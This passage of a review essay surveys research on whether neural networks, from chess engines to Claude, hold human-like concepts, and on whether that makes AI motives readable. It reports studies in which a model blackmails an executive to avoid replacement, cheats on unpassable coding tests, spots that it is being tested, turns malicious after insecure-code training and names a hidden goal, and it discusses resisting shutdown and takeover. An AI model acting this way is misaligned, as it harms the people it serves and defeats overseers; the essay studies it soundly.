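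To test this description, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of moves. The network then solved 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles whose solutions it had found and then lost in this way. Its success rate on a general set of puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random shifts produced. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than undo the caution. The description uses Stockfish's terms and covers the moves that the layers favor, so the network may represent safety quite differently. Even so, people could predict the effect of changing that representation, which is part of what makes a representation legible.

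### Extracting a concept nobody has named

Probes can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Schut and colleagues wanted the ones that AlphaZero has and people lack, so they used its search to supply the labels. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others as clearly worse. If a concept explains the choice, the network's activity should show more of it along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for a direction v in the activity of one layer, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

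v · z⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z⁻<sub>t</sub> at every step t

Here z⁺<sub>t</sub> is the activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻<sub>t</sub> is the same for a rejected line. Suppose a layer had three units, with activities of (2, 1, 4) and then (3, 2, 4) on the preferred line, and (1, 3, 4) and then (1, 2, 5) on the rejected one. Only the first unit is at least as active on the preferred line at both steps, so v would be (1, 0, 0). When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. A real layer has 16,384 units and many directions would fit, so the researchers narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

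Most such directions are useless or already familiar, and the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours knowledge that the program acquired late in training.
- They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in the relevant positions. A useful concept should help this student in new positions after it has trained on a few examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
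- They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

The last filter is a rough test of novelty, because an idea that rarely comes up in recorded games could pass even if grandmasters already know it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four current or former world champions or players of similar strength: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

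| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Based on the percentages, the first three appear to have had 12 puzzles per test and the fourth 16, which means the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

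In one example of what the players were learning, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in an opening position. In the same position, AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Grandmasters know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but using a quiet bishop move to prepare for a queen sacrifice several moves later looked new. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

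Teaching did not always work. One grandmaster, in a lesson on valuing space over material, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle beforehand but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another.

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. Human players learn rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, that guide their attention. AlphaZero more readily gives up material or leaves its king in the centre when the position allows. If they are right, "alien" is a misleading word for much of what lies beyond human play, because it consists of familiar concepts given different priorities.

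Whether the new concepts are legible depends on how strictly one applies the definition used here. The researchers found it hard to put them into words without oversimplifying, and could describe one only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. The grandmasters had to choose moves and were not asked to predict when the direction inside the network would be active. So the study shows that people can learn to use a concept from a superhuman system before anyone can say what it is. It doesn't show what share of such concepts people could learn, because the researchers discarded any that a weaker network failed to pick up. The grandmasters were also among the strongest players alive, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same examples.

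### Maia, a model of human mistakes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) describes Maia, a chess model based on AlphaZero's design but trained to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. Maia has separate versions for different levels of skill. Its accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%, depending on how well the version matched the players. Its lowest accuracy equalled the highest that Stockfish or Leela reached at any level. Adding search made Maia's predictions worse, though search is a large part of why AlphaZero plays so well.

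*Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) replaced the separate versions with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Researchers can therefore give it the same position twice, change only the rating, and compare its internal representations. If the network's novice mistakes came from novice-like representations, information about the position should be missing when the rating is low.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found almost no concepts missing from Maia-2 at any rating, even in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, and a probe trained at one rating also worked at the others.

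They then tried to recover the better moves without giving the network new information. The table shows how often it chose the best move when told that the players were rated below 1200:

| Change to Maia-2 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% |
| Features related to the relevant concept amplified | 42.7% |
| Output layer retrained at the highest rating only | 80.0% |
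| Output layer retrained at all ratings | 82.8% |

The output layer can only reweight the activity it receives, so that activity must have contained most of the information needed to choose a better move. Maia-2's human-like errors therefore don't come from lacking that information, as one might assume. This is a clear case where inferring a model's internals from its behaviour fails, even though the model was built to behave like people.

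But the retraining also helped the network by specializing it, in effect, for one kind of problem at a time. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each concept and tested it on positions where that concept mattered. On positions about other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original. A player has to work out which problem matters, and that may be just what the low-rated setting gets wrong. Human beginners may fail in the same way. Many can point out an attacked piece when asked, but still overlook it during a game. Nobody has run comparable probes on a beginner's brain, so the study can't settle how far Maia-2's errors differ from theirs.

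The rating changes which attention layers most affect the network's move scores. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the successor, Maia-3, by removing each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measuring how much the score of a given move changed. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, out of eight, as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. Quiet moves and blunders showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

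In Litman's puzzle results, checkmates in three moves shifted no more than checkmates in one. The largest shifts came from particular patterns, above all the knight's attack on king and queen. Stronger human players plan further ahead, but these results count against the same explanation here.

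## Human concepts found inside language models

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mostly from material people produced. If training on human data gives a model concepts that people can read, language models are the most likely place to find them.

### One feature for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features for the language of the prompt determined which word the model produced. Of the 27 features in the language-independent part of the circuit, 20 were active for all three prompts.

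The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. People could therefore predict the effect of each change. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

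To measure how often languages share features, Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs and their translations through Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many of the features active in either version were active in both. The overlap was largest in the middle layers. It was larger than in a smaller model, especially between languages that don't share an alphabet, though two models are too few to establish a trend with size. English is still the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the shared features for largeness connect more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

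The experiment is good evidence that people can read these features. It doesn't show that people represent size the way the model does, because it did not compare the features with people's judgements or brain activity.

### A diagnosis with a readable middle step

Lindsey and colleagues also told the model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. These are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned.

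Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the bile duct disorders. So the label "preeclampsia" predicted when the features would be active and roughly what suppressing them would do.

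Other cases were less clear than this textbook one. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a good way to tell two heart conditions apart. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions. They found that the model often combines sensible medical steps with cruder shortcuts.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

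Emotions are a harder test than diagnoses, because people disagree about what an emotion is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which the activity varied on emotionally neutral text. This left one direction, or emotion vector, for each word.

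Any set of labelled stories would yield some direction, so the evidence comes from how the vectors behave on other text. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. Only the number differed between the two messages, so the vector was not just responding to frightening words.

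The arrangement of the emotion vectors also resembled how people judge emotions. The vectors' main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they expect a simple model of word meanings would give a similar arrangement.

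The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Amplifying the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, that would turn an even choice into about a 77% preference. Amplifying the "hostile" vector lowered the score by an average of 303 points.

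They then used a simulated company in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers added or subtracted vectors at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity and counted how often it resorted to blackmail:

| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
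| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of the model. The final version never blackmailed anyone in this scenario, because it recognised too easily that it was being tested.

In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. In the example they describe in detail, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed a cause that was visible in the model's internal activity.

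The labels don't predict every effect. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little "angry" made it more common, but adding a lot made it rarer again, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with.

Unlike a person's mood, which can last through an unrelated task, the emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotion even when the speaker hid it. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with hardly any emotional content. The researchers suggest that the model may instead retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when needed. The vectors also work much the same for any speaker, not only for Claude's own character.

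Much of this seems to come from human text. The researchers applied the same vectors to the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The vectors' activity in the base model correlated with their activity in the finished model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

### Learning concepts by predicting words

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested everyday concepts more broadly with a reverse dictionary task. The model reads example descriptions paired with words, then has to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the intended word 89% of the time.

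The researchers then changed the examples and compared how the model's internal activity arranged the concepts. The arrangement changed little. Its similarity to the arrangement formed with 120 examples was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. The model therefore has a fairly stable map of which concepts are alike.

That map partly resembles the human one. Its similarities between pairs of words correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. It also predicted 52% of people's choices in the odd-one-out judgements described earlier, which is a little over half the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling. The model was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had only descriptions, while people saw photographs.

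In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked what makes some models' maps more human-like than others. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used the answers to build a map for each model, then measured how much of the human map it explained after rotation and rescaling.

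Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a human-like map. Models with wider layers also tended to have more human-like maps. So did larger models overall, but the number of parameters made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other properties. Training on images as well as text seemed to make the maps slightly less human-like, though the sample contained few such models.

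The result for instruction tuning is hard to interpret because these maps come from the models' answers, not their internal activity. A base model may arrange objects sensibly but often fail to answer in the required format, which would add noise to its map. This could also help explain why the result appears to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict people's choices in experiments worse than base models do. FastText also scored surprisingly well, so patterns in which words occur together must already contain some of the human arrangement.

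### Inner layers that fit readers better

In most of the cases so far, a model's outputs looked human, but it was unclear whether its internals were human-like too. Research on reading had found nearly the reverse. Psychologists estimate how long people take to read a word from its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is according to a language model. Beyond a certain model size, larger models gave worse estimates, and some researchers concluded that large models are less human-like.

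Large models predict words too well to match human readers. Suppose a story mentioned an otter called Ludovic two pages ago. The next time the otter appears, a large model may give "Ludovic" a probability of one half, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. A reader may slow down as if the probability were one in a thousand, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) checked whether better estimates were available inside the same models, using 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They fed each layer's activity straight into the output stage, as Sandmann and colleagues did with a chess network, and calculated surprisal from the resulting probabilities. The table shows how much the surprisal from different layers improved predictions of several kinds of human data, beyond what word length and frequency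 already explained. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, where people press a button for each word | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Time the eyes first rest on a word | 34.8 | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| Maze task, where people choose the next word from two | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, a brain response about 0.4 seconds after a word | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |

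Early layers best predicted the quick measures, and late layers best predicted the slower Maze task. The result in the N400 row is less clear, but later layers did better in most of the N400 datasets. They also did better in the dataset in that row when the researchers adjusted for how representations change between layers.

At their best layers, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones. Luck can't explain much of this result, although choosing the best of up to 64 layers gives large models more chances to get a lucky high score. In many of the large models, about 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer score of any model in the same family. But larger models still did worse on one set of Maze data and in several languages other than English.

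A large model's internal layers can match human reading better than its outputs do, but that doesn't mean the model reads as people do. The surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that looks only at the previous word. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers fit people because both make limited use of context. But people are limited by working memory, whereas an early layer has not yet combined much of the text. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group, found that deeper layers fit people better on sentences with difficult grammar. The most human-like layer therefore depends on what people are reading and how researchers measure it.

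### Categories without the finer distinctions

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' representations with the results of classic experiments in which people judged how well about a thousand items fitted categories such as "bird" and "furniture". The models' representations fell into groups that broadly matched the human categories, but they only weakly reflected how typical people consider each member. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

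The researchers also scored how efficiently each set of categories compresses the items:

score = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits needed to identify which group an item belongs to. For eight equally likely animals, that is 1 bit if they are split into two groups of four, and 2 bits if they are split into four pairs. Distortion is how spread out the items in a group are, and β sets how much distortion counts toward the score. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than people's. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are useful in different situations.

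The typicality result is more convincing than the compression result. The models' groups came from an algorithm that searches for groups with as little spread as possible, so they were bound to have low distortion. Human categories serve other purposes, such as deciding what to eat or what to run from.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

The features for smallness and preeclampsia come from a dictionary, the list of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns. A dictionary can make a model look more readable than it is, because it doesn't show the parts of the model it fails to capture.

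When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active before the model begins that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or their dictionary of features lacked the right one.

A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to build it. Dictionaries built only from general text contained very few features for refusing requests. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a hint that models form such features mainly during their training as assistants. Someone who searched only those dictionaries for refusal features would have missed most of them. Even the graph of the multilingual circuit is incomplete, since the features for opposites act on largeness partly by changing the model's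 attention, which the graph does not explain.

A feature's label can also misdescribe what the feature does. Barez and colleagues list a problem called absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature already covers. For example, a feature might respond to robins, gulls and sparrows but not to penguins, because penguins have a separate feature. The label "bird" would then look right until someone tested the feature on a penguin. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, amplifying "known answer" features made the model name a sport for a person it had no information about, as the label suggests. But amplifying "unknown name" features did not make it refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport.

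### When models agree with one another

If many separately trained models arrive at the same concepts, those concepts may come from the world rather than from the quirks of any one network. Huh and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they improve, even when one learns from images and another from text.

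Huh and colleagues measured how similarly two networks represent the same items, for example by giving one network photographs and the other their captions. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists. If four of the ten matched, the item scored 0.4, and the final score was the average over all items. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores between the two kinds were only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance among a thousand items is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

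Xu and colleagues likewise found that, among 67 language models, those that did well on the reverse dictionary task arranged concepts in similar ways, while the weaker ones differed from one another. Models whose arrangement was closer to Llama 3 70B's also tended to do better on other language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text and mostly share one basic design, so they could converge for reasons that don't apply to a brain. Studdiford and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched the human map of objects less well than some open models with much lower scores on reasoning benchmarks. If the best models are still converging with one another, they may be converging on something other than the human map.

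Two models can also give the same answers using different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test for this without knowing the methods. They make variants of a model by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the model's representations are at least as close to another model's as to those of its own variants, the two models probably use the same method. The score is 1 when the test can't distinguish the two models and 0 when it always can.

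The researchers first tried the method on 600 small transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built some to sort the list and others to look for duplicates. All were at least 96% accurate, but the average score between a sorter and a duplicate-finder was 0.01.

They then tested two families of ordinary language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. Earlier researchers had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Most previous examples of networks that give the same answers but work differently inside were built deliberately, but these models came from ordinary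 training. The largest had under 3 billion parameters, so they may have been too small to converge on the same internal workings.

On this task, two models in the Pythia family, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, appeared to use the same method, so a researcher could study the smaller model to help understand the larger one.

### Whether people and language models should converge

Linguists have argued about whether any of this bears on the human mind. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics of their earlier article, which urged linguists to study language models. One common objection is that these models learn only the statistics of strings of words, whereas human grammar is hierarchical. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a model trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound can represent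 more than sound.

To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A rule that moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Futrell and Mahowald cite work in which some networks learned this wrong rule, while others, trained on the same data with a more realistic objective, learned the correct one, which depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure. The data alone therefore don't determine what a network learns.

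The linguist Philip Resnik and others object, based on Marr's levels of analysis, that matching behaviour doesn't imply a matching procedure. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and people differ in important ways, but reply that networks with different designs can arrive at similar representations, citing Huh and colleagues among others. They also point to similarities between transformers and theories of working memory in reading.

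The objection seems stronger than the reply if the question is whether models and people share mechanisms. Huh and colleagues compared artificial networks with one another, and even two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia, can differ. But Futrell and Mahowald mostly defend a more modest claim, that the structures found in models are good hypotheses about the brain. A model doesn't have to work like a person to supply such hypotheses, as long as researchers then test them on people.

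They also think people can explain even complex abilities such as language. In their view, language models represent the kinds of structure that linguists describe, though imperfectly and in an unfamiliar geometric form. Researchers looking for those structures have a better start than they would with a concept nobody has named, because they already know what subjects, clauses and agreement are.

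## The dispute over whether training on human text makes an AI's motives readable

Developers would like to know what a powerful AI system is trying to do before they give it control over anything important. If the system has learned to think in human terms, they may be able to look inside and find out. That hope rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A model that learns to predict human text acquires human concepts, such as honesty, ambition and resentment.
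2. Those concepts govern what the model does, even after further training and in unfamiliar situations.
3. Researchers can find the concepts in the model's internal activity and tell which ones are at work.

If all three hold, inspectors can find out what the system wants. "Wants" here means that something inside the system consistently makes it choose some actions or outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything.

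Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, disputes the first premise because he thinks a system can predict people without thinking as they do. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares mainly attack the second, arguing that something other than human concepts will drive a model's behaviour. John Wentworth, who studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, describes how the first and third could both fail. Jacob Cannell defends the first in its strongest form. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah defend the whole argument with reservations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks models plausibly have human concepts, is less sure that they have human motives, and asks how much safety depends on it.

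### Predicting people and thinking like them

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model may need abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked in order to predict that text well. For example, the internet probably contains lists in which each number is followed by its two prime factors. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes, but predicting the factors from the product is far harder.

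The same asymmetry applies to human mistakes, which people make without trying but a predictor has to work out in advance. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can reproduce a character's errors on stage without being error-prone herself. He argues that predicting everyone who writes online is a different and harder task than being any one of them, so it would be surprising if a model did it by thinking as people do.

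The chess model Maia-2 resembles the actress. Even when it predicted a beginner's blunder, its internal activity contained most of the information it needed to choose a better move.

A reply beneath Yudkowsky's post agrees that human ability sets no upper limit on a text predictor, but denies that a harder task implies an unfamiliar way of thinking. Every real predictor has limited capacity and must use it where it helps most. Modelling people's systematic errors is therefore useful, though modelling their random slips rarely is, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it. Yudkowsky answered that he had been refuting the claim that a model can't become smarter than the text it imitates. His answer defends that narrower point well but leaves his conclusion about how models think unsupported. Evidence against that conclusion would be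 a model that makes a human mistake for the human reason, such as losing track of a carry halfway through a sum.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) imagines aliens who train a language model on their own internet, and asks whether it would think like the aliens or like the language models on Earth. If it would think like Earth's models, the network's design and training shape its thinking more than whoever wrote its training text does. The essay leaves the answer open, and allows that humans, aliens and both kinds of model might all think alike. One reply is that the data must matter for some things, because a model trained on alien text could learn chemistry, which is the same everywhere, but couldn't predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma.

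The essay also gives little weight to shared mistakes as evidence. There are many ways to be wrong, and a model may look like a distracted person just because the two are about equally good at a task. Error consistency, which adjusts for accuracy, answers part of this objection but can't show why two observers fail on the same items.

One reader listed 15 papers in response that compare language models with human brains. The essay's author replied that the papers seemed to show that the models resemble the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole. Another reader suggested training a person and a new transformer on the same partly predictable sequence, played as sound to the person and given as tokens to the model. If both mispredicted the same later parts, that would be evidence against the essay, because neither would have learned its errors from human writing.

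Cannell, by contrast, thinks the data largely settles the matter. He has argued since 2015 that brains and deep-learning systems work in essentially the same way, and he describes language models as distillations of human brains. (Distilling a network means training another one on its outputs.) In his view, models and brains arrive at similar representations because they learn from much the same data with similar objectives, and physics allows few efficient ways to learn. He expects real aliens to be stranger than today's language models.

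A critic objected that this argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that learned from the same data with the same objective. Nobody, the critic said, would expect it to think like a person. Cannell replied that the predictor would simulate actual human brains. The critic answered that a simulated person inside a system needn't be the part that chooses the system's actions.

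The arithmetic results fit poorly with Cannell's view. Human text contains many explanations of how to carry a 1, but Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to estimate the size of the sum and look up its last digit. The features for smallness that it uses in English, French and Chinese fit his view better. His claim would be seriously weakened if models trained on more human text imitated people better while their representations became less like those in human brains. Cannell doesn't think that a human-like model is automatically safe, since two agents can have exactly the same picture of the world and still try to kill each other.

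### Having the concept of honesty and being moved by it

A model has to keep track of who is lying to predict the transcript of a trial. It needs the concept of honesty to predict what the truthful witness, the perjurer and the lawyer who exposes the perjury will each say. Researchers who find that concept inside the model with a probe therefore learn nothing about which of these people the model resembles when it acts for itself.

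Researchers learn more from changing a concept inside a model than from finding it there, but the result can still mislead them. If they remove the feature for honesty and the model behaves differently, they still don't know its motive. An honest person would behave differently without the concept, but so would a con artist, who uses it to work out what will sound sincere. To tell the two apart, researchers have to leave the concept in place and test whether the model's behavior changes when honesty is rewarded more or less.

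| System | Has the concept | Acts differently without it | Stays honest when lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses honesty to deceive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the concept but doesn't use it in decisions | Yes | No | Only by luck |

Adding the "desperate" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made blackmail more common, so the model's emotion vectors pass the test in the third column. This result identifies a cause of the behaviour, but not what the model was trying to achieve.

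Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI with human-readable concepts to have human-readable motives. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that engineers don't assemble today's AIs from mechanisms they understand. In Carlsmith's restatement of the book's argument, training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to highly rewarded behaviour, but that lead to disaster in more powerful systems or new situations. The book's main comparison is with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that current systems already show warning signs of "weird alien drives".

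If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a model could be full of human concepts that researchers can read, yet the model might use them all only as tools. Researchers would find a detailed understanding of honesty but might miss the drive that determines how the model uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares also put little weight on a chatbot's assurances, because a model trained on human text and sold as a friendly assistant would give them whatever its motives.

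That makes it hard to say what evidence would change their minds. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often learn only from bad cases. They took the erratic behaviour of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but didn't take the lack of more such episodes as evidence that it is easier. If strange behaviour in new situations supports the theory, good behaviour there has to count against it. Stronger evidence would come from powerful systems that had real opportunities to act against their developers undetected and consistently declined, if researchers could identify a human concept that made them decline.

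Carlsmith thinks AIs are more likely, though not certain, to have human-like motives because of the order in which they learn. A language model learns what helpfulness and honesty are before developers train it to be helpful or honest, so later training has those concepts to work with. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept until recently. Carlsmith also observed that AIs had misbehaved mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown, rather than to pursue some bizarre long-term goal. But some of the reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI recorded in their tests struck him as the work of a strange mind, and he thinks it quite plausible that today's models would turn out to have alien motives if people understood them better.

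Carlsmith then asks how human-like safe motives need to be. An AI that people trusted to run the whole future would need almost perfect values, but one that follows instructions mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Rejecting an action is different from trying to make it as rare as possible. For example, someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie now, even if she knows that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares such motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make on specially designed pictures but are still reliable enough to use.

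This lowers the standard inspectors have to meet, but they still have to predict when the AI will refuse, and Carlsmith admits that strange motives make this harder. He also takes seriously the worry that an AI with a long-term goal will look for a way around its rules. An AI that won't lie, for example, may find a route to power that doesn't require lying. His view would look much weaker if models that had reliably refused in tests kept finding such routes in ordinary use.

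### What lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues think human text supplies much of an AI's character as well as its concepts. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, because it has to predict what they will say and do. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

Their most striking evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the prompts asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this effect. This makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is. Someone who sabotages your code is probably malicious, but someone who writes insecure code at your request is just following instructions.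 In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

If models work this way, researchers have reason to be optimistic about inspecting them. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as paranoia or resentment. They also expect a model to represent its own deception much as it represents deception in a story, so researchers have plenty of examples to learn from. The trait should also be active inside the model while it affects the model's behaviour.

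They warn, however, that features inherited from human text may be easier to read than those that later training creates. If so, researchers who study the features they can read would overestimate how much a model inherits. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to later training. But such features are often involved in refusing requests and in answering questions about the model's emotions, behaviors that inspectors care about a great deal.

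A motive that is easy to read can also be weak evidence of a model's actual goals. Anthropic researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping at a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips". Nothing in its training plausibly rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in stories about AI takeover.

The persona selection model doesn't say what, if anything, lies behind the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

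| View | Behind the Assistant | Is knowing the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals of its own | Yes |
| Actor | Another human-like character playing the Assistant | Only if the actor stays in role |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant may turn bad | Not always |
| Router | A simple mechanism that picks which character to play | Not always |
| Shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |

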